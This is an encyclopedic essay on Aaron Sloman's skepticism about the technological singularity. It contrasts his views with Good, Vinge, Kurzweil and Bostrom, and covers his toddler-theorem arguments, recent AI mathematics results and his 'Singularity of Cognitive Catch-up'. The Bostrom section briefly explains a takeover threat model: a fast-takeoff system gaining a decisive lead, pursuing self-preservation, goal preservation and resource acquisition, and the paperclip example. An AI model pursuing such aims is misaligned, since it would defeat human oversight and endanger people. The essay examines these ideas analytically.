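# Aaron Sloman's skepticism of the singularity and his "Singularity of Cognitive Catch-up"

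## Sloman and the forecasts of Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom

Aaron Sloman (born 1936) is a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher who doubts forecasts of a technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast or so deeply that people cannot foresee what follows. He holds that the forecasters understand too little about human and animal intelligence. He has also proposed a different singularity, the Singularity of Cognitive Catch-up, at which individual learners can no longer catch up with what humanity already knows. His main texts on the subject are short: a note in the online edition of his 1978 book, which he revised in July 2017, and a 2012 commentary on the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The forecasts are far longer and more detailed. The best known come from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil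 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Sloman took a first degree in mathematics and physics at Cape Town in 1956 and went to Oxford to continue with mathematics, but philosophy "gradually seduced" him, as he recalls in *AI and the study of mind* (2002). His 1962 doctoral thesis, *Knowing and understanding*, defended some of Kant's ideas about mathematical knowledge. It aimed to show that some truths are both synthetic and necessary, meaning that they are not true just because of what their words mean, yet could not have been otherwise. After two years at Hull, he moved to Sussex in 1964. Around 1969 he met Max Clowes, a researcher in machine vision, who kept telling him to drop his way of doing philosophy and write AI programs. His first AI paper, in 1971, attacked the field's reliance on logic and argued that reasoning with diagrams is sometimes more useful. At Sussex he helped develop what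 the American Philosophical Association, in *Aaron Sloman Awarded the 2020 Barwise Prize* (2020), calls the world's first academic program in cognitive science. He held a chair in artificial intelligence and cognitive science there and, from 1991, another at Birmingham, where he continued his research after formally retiring in 2001. His best-known book, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), argued that building, testing and debugging computer models of the mind could illuminate old philosophical problems, though he did not promise that this would be easy or quick.

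### The intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress before anyone had tied it to thinking machines. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the link to machines. He had the core of the idea by 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows.

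Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the version that later writers quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people can. The machines it designed would in turn be better designers, and so on. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

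Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He believed designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered his own theory, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons work together in assemblies. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what its successors would be like, since machines would design them on their own principles. His argument does not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take.

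Over the next half century, writers developed the idea into versions that did not always look like the same idea. Eden (2016) drew on almost a decade of work with supporters and critics in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project. He concluded that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (minds far beyond the human range). Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom each draw on all three, but in very different proportions.

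### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

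Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single superhuman entity. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that together they would count as superhumanly intelligent. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain itself. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady growth of computing power over the preceding decades. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

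Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for routes to the singularity that build on human intelligence. He thought they would very likely be much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and extending a working mind should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building one. His suggested projects ranged from the modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to connecting electronics to the nervous system, where he thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. The Internet was progressing fastest of everything on his list, and he thought it might bring about the singularity first. He had hoped amplification would be safer than pure AI, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure, because enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite" and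 would keep the competitive instincts of their evolutionary past.

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that prediction would fail. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, which is slow. Humans can simulate the possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from other animals, and that they would put some of their effort into creating still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded".

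Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different and greater kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagines the weak kind, but that the world after the singularity would be one of strong superhumanity. Science fiction writers were the first to find such a world hard to imagine. When they tried to extrapolate carefully, they found "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge offered only analogies for what lies behind it, chiefly the rise of humankind.

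Vinge also described what the world would look like if he were wrong. Some of his contemporaries suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Growth in hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain it, and nothing would ever "wake up". But Vinge believed that if a singularity is possible, it will come, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

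### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of tools to design the next. He mainly tracks the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money will buy. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only one part of this trend. By his account, the growth began with electromechanical calculators and continued through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors before integrated circuits existed. Each of these technologies reached its limits and another replaced it, so he expects the end of the present one to make little difference to the trend.

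He blames most failures of foresight on the habit of assuming that change is linear. Thirty doublings multiply the starting amount by about a billion, far more than a linear projection would predict.

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. He sets the singularity at 2045, a date he calculates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimates that one human brain can perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion people, a round figure for humanity, could perform 10²⁶. If the trend holds, a thousand dollars will buy that capacity by the mid-2040s. He assumes that the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together.

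Kurzweil expects the people of 2045 to merge with the machines through microscopic robots that travel in the brain's blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the seat of abstract thought, to computers outside the body. In time, most of a person's thinking would take place in the artificial part. Eden therefore counts Kurzweil among those who foresee a singularity of superintelligent humans, which its adherents usually describe in utopian terms, with an end to disease, aging and hunger.

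In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates, the law of accelerating returns, and the merger of humans with AI, which he expects in the 2030s. He changed more of his account of how AI would reach human level. Much of his 2005 case concerned reverse-engineering the brain from increasingly detailed scans, whereas the 2024 book relies on deep learning and large language models, which had become fluent in conversation without a detailed model of the brain. His definition of the singularity also shifted in emphasis, from technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life to the expansion of our minds, millions of times over, once they are no longer confined to the skull.

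### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom prefers to avoid the word "singularity" because he thinks people have used it in too many senses. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a reply to Bostrom, for instance, applies it to any technology that moves beyond human capabilities through self-improvement, and gives the tools engineers use to make other tools as a harmless example. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom instead uses the terms "intelligence explosion", in Good's sense, and "superintelligence", which he defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify.

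A superintelligence might do what a human mind does, only much faster, or it might consist of many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains that the second arrangement suits tasks that divide into parallel parts. Bostrom adds a third form, a mind that is better in quality, as human minds are better than those of other animals. He examines five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, the emulation of a scanned brain in software, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. He considers AI the most plausible.

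Bostrom is more guarded about dates than Vinge or Kurzweil. He opens with economic history, which seems to show a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. On the estimates he cites, the world economy took 224,000 years to double when people hunted and gathered, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. He does not base a forecast on this pattern. He thinks human-level machine intelligence has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but that it might come considerably sooner or much later.

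What he adds to Good is a way of thinking about speed:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. It comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and, once the system is capable enough, the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain in intelligence requires. It depends on how hard it is to find better algorithms, supply more knowledge and add hardware.

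An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose that developers put in 10 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 2 units, so the system gains 5 points a year. Once it reaches 100 points, suppose it can contribute a tenth of its score in design effort each year. It then adds 10 units, as much as its developers do, and the yearly gain rises to 20 ÷ 2 = 10 points. At 200 points, the total effort is 30 units and the gain is 15 points. But if each point took 6 units by then, the gain would be back at 5 points and there would be no explosion.

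Bostrom's "crossover" is the moment when the system's own contribution overtakes everyone else's. In the example, this happens at 100 points. Well beyond the crossover, the developers' share hardly matters, and if recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, here doubling about every fourteen years. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, growth is faster than exponential and the equation gives infinite intelligence at a finite date, though physical limits would intervene before then.

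Bostrom thinks that recalcitrance could well be low around the human level. A single missing insight might be all that holds a system back, or enough hardware might already exist to run the finished program many times over. He therefore thinks a takeoff is more likely to last between minutes and a few years than to last decades, though he does not rule out a slow one.

Speed matters to Bostrom because a system that went through a fast takeoff might gain a decisive lead over every rival, human or machine, before anyone could respond. Its intelligence would not guarantee good aims, since he holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Whatever the goal, certain intermediate steps help to achieve it, such as staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. In his standard illustration, a superintelligence told to make paperclips converts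 the Earth into paperclips, including people, because they are made of usable material and not out of ill will.

### Three different claims

Vinge's central claim is that humans cannot predict what will happen after superhuman minds appear. This would hold even if those minds turned out to be kind, and it does not require progress to follow a smooth curve afterward. Vinge thought human extinction was possible, but his claim does not depend on it.

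Kurzweil's claim is about a rate of growth, and it is in tension with Vinge's. He grants that it is hard to see past the singularity, yet he describes life after it in detail, including where people will do their thinking. If the exponential trend in computing broke, his predicted dates would no longer hold. Bostrom's warning would still apply because it is conditional: disaster is likely if someone builds a superintelligent agent without first solving the problem of its goals, whether that happens in 2045 or a century later.

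Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom also differ over who becomes superintelligent. Kurzweil expects it to be people, extended by their machines. Bostrom worries chiefly about a separate machine with its own goals, and Vinge allowed for either. Eden traces much of the confusion in the public debate to this ambiguity, because "singularity" now refers both to one of the greatest threats to human existence and to humanity's greatest transcendence.

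## Sloman's argument that intelligence is too poorly understood

Sloman's note on "Singularity" does not name Vinge, Kurzweil or Bostrom. It answers anyone who predicts how soon machine intelligence will match or overtake human intelligence, which is all that "singularity" means there. The note takes up less than a page of the online book, where Sloman placed it just before the 1978 Epilogue. Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

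1. Nobody can say when machines will match natural intelligence without a good idea of what natural intelligence includes.
2. Natural intelligence includes an ability to understand and reason about unfamiliar spatial structures and processes. Toddlers who cannot yet speak have it, and so do some other animals. It seems to be a precursor of the abilities of ancient mathematicians such as Euclid and Archimedes.
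3. AI is not close to matching this ability, although theorem-proving programs outdo most people at logic, arithmetic and algebra.
4. The people who make the predictions have analyzed natural intelligence only shallowly.
5. Their predictions therefore have no sound basis.

Sloman's argument depends on an unstated premise, that a forecaster must know what natural intelligence includes. This is also the easiest premise to dispute. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything, so engineers might also produce it by searching on a large enough scale. Sloman writes in his book that a system with little initial knowledge can learn only by relatively blind trial and error, and that this apparently took evolution millions of years. This partly answers the objection, but the answer gets weaker as computers run each trial faster.

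Sloman's conclusion is modest. He writes, "I am not claiming that AI systems will never match natural intelligence," and claims only that there are deep challenges which most researchers in AI, neuroscience and cognitive science have not noticed. Elsewhere he goes further. In the 1978 Epilogue he did not expect the remaining problems to be solved within a hundred years. In an endnote of July 2015 he wrote that only people who do not understand the gaps between AI and the products of evolution can believe that machines will surpass human intelligence in the next few decades. He thought that "perhaps in the next few centuries" we would understand enough. To support these forecasts, Sloman needs evidence that the gap is large, because not knowing how far away the goal is does not show that it is centuries away. He looks for that evidence in what animals and small children can do.

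### Toddler theorems

The animals on Sloman's lists include squirrels, crows, elephants, apes, hunting mammals and birds that build nests. Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell argued in *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems* (2007) that scientists and engineers have not yet rediscovered the full variety of powerful information-processing mechanisms that evolution produced. Altricial animals are helpless at birth and develop slowly. By 2015 Sloman granted that machines beat most people at chess and at finding patterns in large collections of text or images. But he knew of no AI system that could start with the mind of a baby, develop as a toddler does and grow up to be a mathematician, a ballet dancer or a plumber.

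Sloman calls the early stages of this development "toddler theorems". These are facts that a child first discovers by trying things out and later sees could not be otherwise. *Why (and how) did biological evolution produce mathematicians?* gives the example of a string tied to a toy, where pulling the string first straightens it and only then moves the toy. Another example is that counting a row of objects from the left gives the same result as counting it from the right. An abstract from the University of Sussex adds that you cannot get your feet into your slippers by sliding them around on the floor. It also adapts a case from Kant, in which a child walks along a row of houses and back again. The child at first just observes that the houses come in reverse order on the way back, and later sees that they must.

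The online book has a more mathematical example, the transitivity of one-to-one correspondence. Two collections correspond one to one if each thing in one pairs with exactly one thing in the other, with nothing left over. Suppose a child lays a table so that the cups correspond one to one with the saucers, and the saucers with the spoons. Then the cups must also correspond one to one with the spoons. Each cup leads to a saucer, and that saucer leads to a spoon. Two different cups cannot lead to the same spoon, because they have different saucers and different saucers have different spoons. No spoon is left out, because every spoon belongs to a saucer and every saucer to a cup. This reasoning doesn't depend on the number or kind of objects, so it holds for any collections.

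Counting relies on one-to-one correspondence being transitive. Someone who counts seven cups in the kitchen and seven spoons in the dining room has paired each collection with the words "one" to "seven", but has never paired cups with spoons. Sloman points out that without transitivity, they could compare the two collections only by matching cups with spoons directly. Children often do not grasp that the relation has to be transitive until they are five or six.

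If a learner that only collects statistics checked a thousand tables and found no exception, it could estimate the chance that the next table will also conform. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from an unbroken run of successes, puts that chance at 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. More conforming tables would bring the figure closer to 100%. But even 100% would not show that every table must conform, which is what the child has understood. For this reason, Sloman (2019) argued in an Oxford talk, *Why current AI and neuroscience fail to replicate or explain ancient forms*, that mechanisms which derive probabilities from evidence cannot explain the achievements of ancient mathematicians.

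He does not think logic explains them either. A program can deduce transitivity from axioms and definitions, but Sloman is certain that nobody first discovered it that way, and finds it wildly implausible that a five-year-old does. Euclid worked more than two thousand years before modern logic existed. In 2018 Sloman found a related point in Turing's doctoral thesis. On his reading, Turing held that computers are capable of mathematical ingenuity but not intuition, and did not explain why.

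Sloman is more tentative about what should replace statistics and logic. In *Natural Vision and Mathematics*, Sloman (2016) built on the psychologist J. J. Gibson's idea that animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. He argued that the mechanisms behind ancient geometry must also enable animals and people to perceive constraints on what is possible, and wrote that AI systems for vision and reasoning lacked such abilities. In *The biological bases of mathematical competences*, he conjectured that evolution gave humans and several other species innate knowledge about environments that contain three-dimensional structures and processes. In his account, the young first pick up useful generalizations by exploring, then go through a "phase transition" to a new architecture that generates conclusions they previously had to learn case by case. In his Oxford talk, he suggested that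 this might require new models of computation, perhaps based on chemistry inside neurons, which mixes discrete and continuous change. He did not present these ideas as a finished theory, and in 2019 he still counted the question of how brains made the ancient discoveries possible among the unsolved problems of his 1978 book.

*Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* (2026) agrees with him about deduction but explains discovery differently. No procedure can decide every question of validity in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. Even where one exists, a brute-force search can take far too much computation to be a practical way of finding new mathematics. The paper concludes that mathematical innovation is at its core pattern matching from the physical world. If so, programs that learn patterns from a wide enough range of experience may be closer to Euclid than Sloman allows. But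 pattern matching mainly explains how someone reaches a conjecture. It is less clear how it would explain the child's later step, from noticing that the houses always come in reverse order to seeing that they must.

### The exchange with Schmidhuber

In 2012 Sloman raised his objection in a commentary on Schmidhuber's essay *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. Schmidhuber, who was building learning systems and forecasting where they would lead, had updated the essay for a Springer volume on the singularity, where Sloman's commentary follows it as Chapter 4A. Schmidhuber claimed that the intervals between the great breakthroughs of history have been shrinking in a regular way and converge on a date around 2040. Infinitely many intervals can fit into a finite time if they shrink fast enough. If the first lasts 80 years, the next 40, the next 20 and so on, the total never exceeds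 160 years.

Sloman asked what Schmidhuber's systems could do. He did not discuss the historical pattern, unlike Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, who objected in Chapter 4B that Schmidhuber had picked advances to suit his own kind of AI. Schmidhuber had reported that his programs outperformed their rivals on various benchmarks. Sloman did not doubt that the demonstrations were impressive, but it was not clear to him that the benchmarks had much to do with human or animal intelligence, or that the work would help to bridge the "enormous gaps" between machines and squirrels or toddlers. Reading handwritten characters, for example, did not interest him. He saw no objective standard of correctness in it, so training only taught a program to reproduce the labels people had chosen, without explaining why those labels were right.

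Sloman objected mainly to how Schmidhuber had defined the problem. In the essay, a learning robot has a single life of discrete time steps, t = 1, 2, …, T. At each step it receives a list of numbers x(t) from its environment and carries out an action y(t), another list of numbers, which may affect what it receives later. It tries to maximize its future success. Sloman called this data mining in a stream of vectors, where the outputs influence later inputs in "some totally unexplained way". An animal, by contrast, has many senses working at once and out of step with one another, including touch, balance and the sense of where its limbs are, and it has to control hands, legs, wings or a tongue.

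Sloman's own test is the toy crane problem. A robot sees a picture of a model crane and builds it from Meccano, a construction kit of perforated metal strips, nuts and bolts. The complexity of the structure it perceives keeps changing as it builds. Two parts form one pair, ten form 45 and twenty form 190, and which of these relationships matter depends on what the robot is about to do. Sloman could not see how a stream of vectors, perhaps all of the same length, related to such a task. He had pointed machine learning researchers to the crane and some related problems, but none had returned with a demonstration.

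This objection does not show that the framework excludes the crane. A robot's camera delivers the same number of pixels in every frame, whatever is in front of it, and a program can build as complex a description from those frames as it needs. Large language models also produce text in discrete steps, one fragment at a time, yet they can write long mathematical proofs. The objection is still right that Schmidhuber's definition fits almost any task and therefore gives little idea of how a machine would solve this one.

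Since Schmidhuber expected to surpass human abilities within decades, Sloman also asked for examples of Schmidhuber's techniques matching "outstanding school children or university students", leaving Newton, Einstein and Mozart for later. The examples could come from mathematics, science, engineering, music or language, or involve solving toy puzzles. He wanted each one to include a detailed analysis of how the machine worked and any differences from how a human works. He proposed that people inside and outside machine learning meet to agree on a set of challenges and later judge progress together.

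### Olympiads, programming contests and open problems

Sloman made these objections before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. His Oxford talk and the latest revision of the online book both date from 2019, so his view of today's language models can only be inferred from what he wrote about earlier systems. In the online edition, he judged the successes of deep learning and other statistical approaches to be "narrowly bounded by the data used". He argued that humans, and possibly some other animals, can extrapolate because they have generative theories that let them work out cases they have never met. He added that this needed a fuller explanation elsewhere.

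AI systems have since matched the best schoolchildren at mathematics. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). At the 2025 ICPC, a comparable programming contest for university students, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

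By late 2026 AI was also solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes a "reckoning" among mathematicians over these successes.

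These results are strong evidence against one reading of "narrowly bounded by the data used". No training data contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had one. The theorem is also a statement of impossibility, and Sloman had singled out the grasp of impossibility as something current AI lacked. The results are still consistent with a weaker reading, that learning systems do well only in areas where people have already written a great deal, such as mathematics.

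Sloman's note is also narrow in scope. He wrote that theorem provers did not seem close to making discoveries like those of Euclid, Zeno and Archimedes. He is most interested in how such discoveries began, which he thinks happened long before there were mathematics teachers. Solving an open problem with the help of everything mathematicians have written is a different achievement, though hardly a lesser one.

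A perfect score at the Olympiad does not imply that a machine can build the toy crane. An Olympiad contestant reads a problem and writes an answer, while the crane builder has to see in a picture how the strips overlap, find an order in which they will go together, and handle small nuts and bolts. Building the crane, unlike solving Olympiad problems, resembles what Sloman's squirrels, birds and toddlers do.

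### Performance and mechanism

Sloman could also reply that performance does not show how a machine works. In his book, he says that the Turing test has no philosophical significance because it measures only external behavior. He gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. As it runs, a compiler builds temporary structures that never appear in its output, and printing them out may require major reprogramming. Similarly, a machine's correct proof does not by itself show whether the machine saw why the theorem must be true.

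Sloman expressed a similar view in 1978. Just before finishing the book, he read a review of a doctoral thesis by D. Lenat about a program that invented the concept of a prime number for itself. Sloman had not read the thesis. He called the program an important step, but thought it probably did not have a very deep understanding of the concepts it created.

Understanding is hard to tell from recall. In a study described in the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, researchers gave ChatGPT-4, an early model, a problem from Plato in which Socrates asks an uneducated boy how to double the area of a square. The boy first suggests doubling the sides, which would make the area four times as large, and Socrates leads him to see that the new square needs sides as long as the old one's diagonal. To see whether ChatGPT would draw on knowledge it already held or develop its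 own solution, the researchers introduced deliberate errors and new variants of the problem. Variants help because a memorized answer may not fit them, but they still test only behavior.

Machines may do mathematics differently from people. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* argues that human cognitive limits have shaped mathematics, because when mathematicians reach an impasse, someone invents a formalism that makes the problem manageable. AI agents do not share those limits, so they may not need the same formalisms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) leaves open whether AI mathematicians will work much as humans do or develop "alien forms of mathematics".

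But a difference in mechanism is a weak objection to a forecast about what machines will be able to do. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by its performance, and a machine that can design better machines could start an intelligence explosion without grasping necessity as a child does. Sloman's reply supports his view of human and animal minds, but it does little to support his doubts about the singularity unless the missing mechanism causes observable failures.

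To be testable, Sloman's claim that AI is far from matching animals and toddlers must come with some idea of what would close the gap. His book argues that explaining how something is possible is a core part of science even when the explanation is not falsifiable, but that does not exempt a claim about a gap from this requirement. In 2012 he asked for strong performances together with an account of how the machine produced them, so he did not invent the demand for a mechanism after machines had begun to succeed. But nobody can yet explain in full how a large language model arrives at a proof. Until someone can, his demand means that no contest result can refute his claim, and also that he cannot show that the machines lack what children have.

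The crane and the toddler theorems make better tests, because a machine could pass or fail them whatever its mechanism. A demanding version would train a robot to handle objects, without any mathematical text, and see whether it came to treat the transitivity of one-to-one correspondence as needing no further checking. Some researchers who share Sloman's diagnosis are trying less radical remedies than his. *The Missing Root* (2026) compares a language model trained only on text to a mind in a dark room that receives telegraph messages about a world it has never touched. Its remedy is to add continuous shapes and positions to the model's input alongside the words, without any new chemistry of computation. If such models learned to build the crane, Sloman would have been right that something was missing, but current methods would have been enough to supply it.

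## The Singularity of Cognitive Catch-up

Sloman's doubts about the forecasts concern what machines can do, while his Singularity of Cognitive Catch-up concerns what people can learn. Humanity's knowledge accumulates, but every child starts again with almost none of it. The singularity is the point, which may come, when there is so much to learn that individual learners can no longer keep pace. They need not be less clever than their predecessors, and could understand the next result if they lived long enough to reach it. This differs from Vinge's example of a dog's mind, which he doubted would reach a human insight even with a thousand years to think.

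Sloman does not discuss the idea in his note on "Singularity" or his commentary on Schmidhuber. He gives no date for it there, offers no remedy and does not say whether machines would face the same limit. The definition also does not specify how much a learner has to catch up with. If it means everything humanity knows, people passed that point long ago, since nobody can read a large library in a lifetime, yet they kept making discoveries. Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, traces human success to cumulative culture, the stock of knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. Nobody has to know all of it for it to be useful. Sloman's idea is stronger if it applies to each field separately, so that the catch-up time is the number of years a learner needs before they can contribute something new to that field.

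### A model of catch-up time

A simple model, which is an illustration and not Sloman's own, makes the limit exact. Let K be the knowledge a person needs before contributing to a field, and r the amount that person can learn in a year. The catch-up time is K/r. Someone who starts learning at 5, catches up at 25 and works until 65 has a catch-up time of 20 years and 40 productive years. If K grows by 1% a year and r stays fixed, a person who starts t years from now will have roughly

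productive years = 60 − 20 × 1.01ᵗ

After 50 years, learners catch up at about age 38 and have 27 productive years left. After 100 years, they have 6. None remain once K has tripled, because catching up then takes all 60 years between the ages of 5 and 65. At 1% growth a year, K triples in about 110 years.

Doubling r postpones the end by about 70 years, which is how long K takes to double. Any one-time improvement in learning only delays the end by a fixed period. To keep the 40 productive years permanently, r would have to grow by 1% a year as well. The date also depends on K growing exponentially. If K instead grew each year by a constant 1% of its present size, it would take 200 years to triple.

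So far the model assumes that knowledge grows regardless of how many productive years people have, but the people who have caught up are the ones who produce it. Suppose instead that the growth rate of K falls in proportion to their productive years. K then slows as it approaches the limit and never quite reaches it, so discovery declines over a long period but never stops. Learners would still have about 17 productive years after 110 years, and about 5 after 200. This slowdown happens only as long as people make the discoveries.

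### Specialization, teaching and tools

Specialization reduces K. A learner who covers half a field has half as much to learn, which gains the same 70 years as doubling r. But specialists usually need to work in teams, and learning to work together also takes time. If ten people divide up a field that takes 20 years to learn, each needs 2 years for their own part. If each person also spends six months learning each colleague's part, that adds 4.5 years, for a total of 6.5. With twenty people, each person's own part takes only 1 year, but the colleagues' parts take 9.5, for a total of 10.5. The arithmetic also leaves out discoveries that depend on combining two distant parts of a field, which may not occur to anyone who knows only one of them.

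Better teaching raises r. In 1978 Sloman compared the invention of computing to the inventions of writing and the printing press combined. He predicted it would transform education, but expected only a tiny effect on most people in the short run. In the online edition he wrote that the world had changed a lot since then, "but not enough" in this respect.

AI tutors may bring the change closer. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around solving problems together. The median gain in test scores was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the typical student spent 49 minutes on the tutored lesson, compared with 60 in class. In the model, that more than doubles r. But the trial covered only two introductory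 lessons and tested students right after each one, so it is weak evidence about twenty years of education. The researchers also gave the tutor worked solutions, which are plentiful for introductory physics but scarce at the edge of a field, where the last years of catching up take place.

Shorter theories reduce K by replacing many separate results with a few principles. The blog post *Against the Burden of Knowledge* disputes the idea that knowledge simply piles up, arguing that new theories supersede old ones. A reader replied that students still learn Newton's mechanics because it is a very good approximation in simple conditions, and that whoever develops a new theory must also master the old one to explain why the new one is better. If so, a shorter theory reduces what later generations must learn, but the people who produce it have to learn both.

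Tools that supply some of the knowledge also reduce K, since a learner only has to know how to use them. But people may rely on a tool for things they still need to understand. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students received different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this loss. The same technology can therefore raise r or merely hide how little someone has learned.

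### The burden of knowledge

Economists have looked for signs that catching up is getting harder, though not to test Sloman's idea. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) modeled inventors who must learn what is already known before they can add to it. As the amount they must learn grows, they can study for longer or narrow their expertise. Jones argued that narrower expertise reduces what each inventor can do alone, which leads to more teamwork and slower economic growth.

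Jones derived six predictions from the model and tested them on data about individual inventors and their US patents. Over time, inventors should train for longer, specialize more and work in larger teams. At any one time, inventors in fields with more to learn should specialize more and work in larger teams, but they should not train for longer, because people choose their fields and few would choose one that demanded many extra years of study for no extra reward. Instead, they take on a narrower part of the field. The data were consistent with all six predictions. Per decade, the age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years, team size rose by about 17%, and the chance that an inventor would switch fields between patents fell by about 6%.

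These changes are slower than in the illustrative model, where catch-up time rises by about 2 years in the first decade. At a steady 0.6 years per decade, rising catch-up time would take more than six centuries to use up 40 productive years. But the age at first invention probably understates how fast K is growing, because inventors have also been narrowing their fields. A first patent is also a fairly modest achievement. According to Zender's *Burden of Knowledge*, the peak age for groundbreaking discoveries rose from 30 in 1900 to nearly 40 by 2000. That is about a year per decade, though the age at which people start making such discoveries need not have risen as much.

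*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) examines research results rather than careers. It measures research productivity as a growth rate, such as that of the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the number of researchers working to produce that growth. Zender cites its figures that doubling the number of transistors takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and that overall research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

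*Against the Burden of Knowledge* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without going any faster. The car may be climbing a hill, or its engine may be wearing out. Research productivity could likewise fall because the burden of knowledge is growing, because research institutions waste resources, or because useful ideas have become rarer, even for people who know their field thoroughly. Bloom's figures cannot separate these causes, so they are weaker evidence for Sloman's limit than Jones's data on when inventors start and how narrowly they work.

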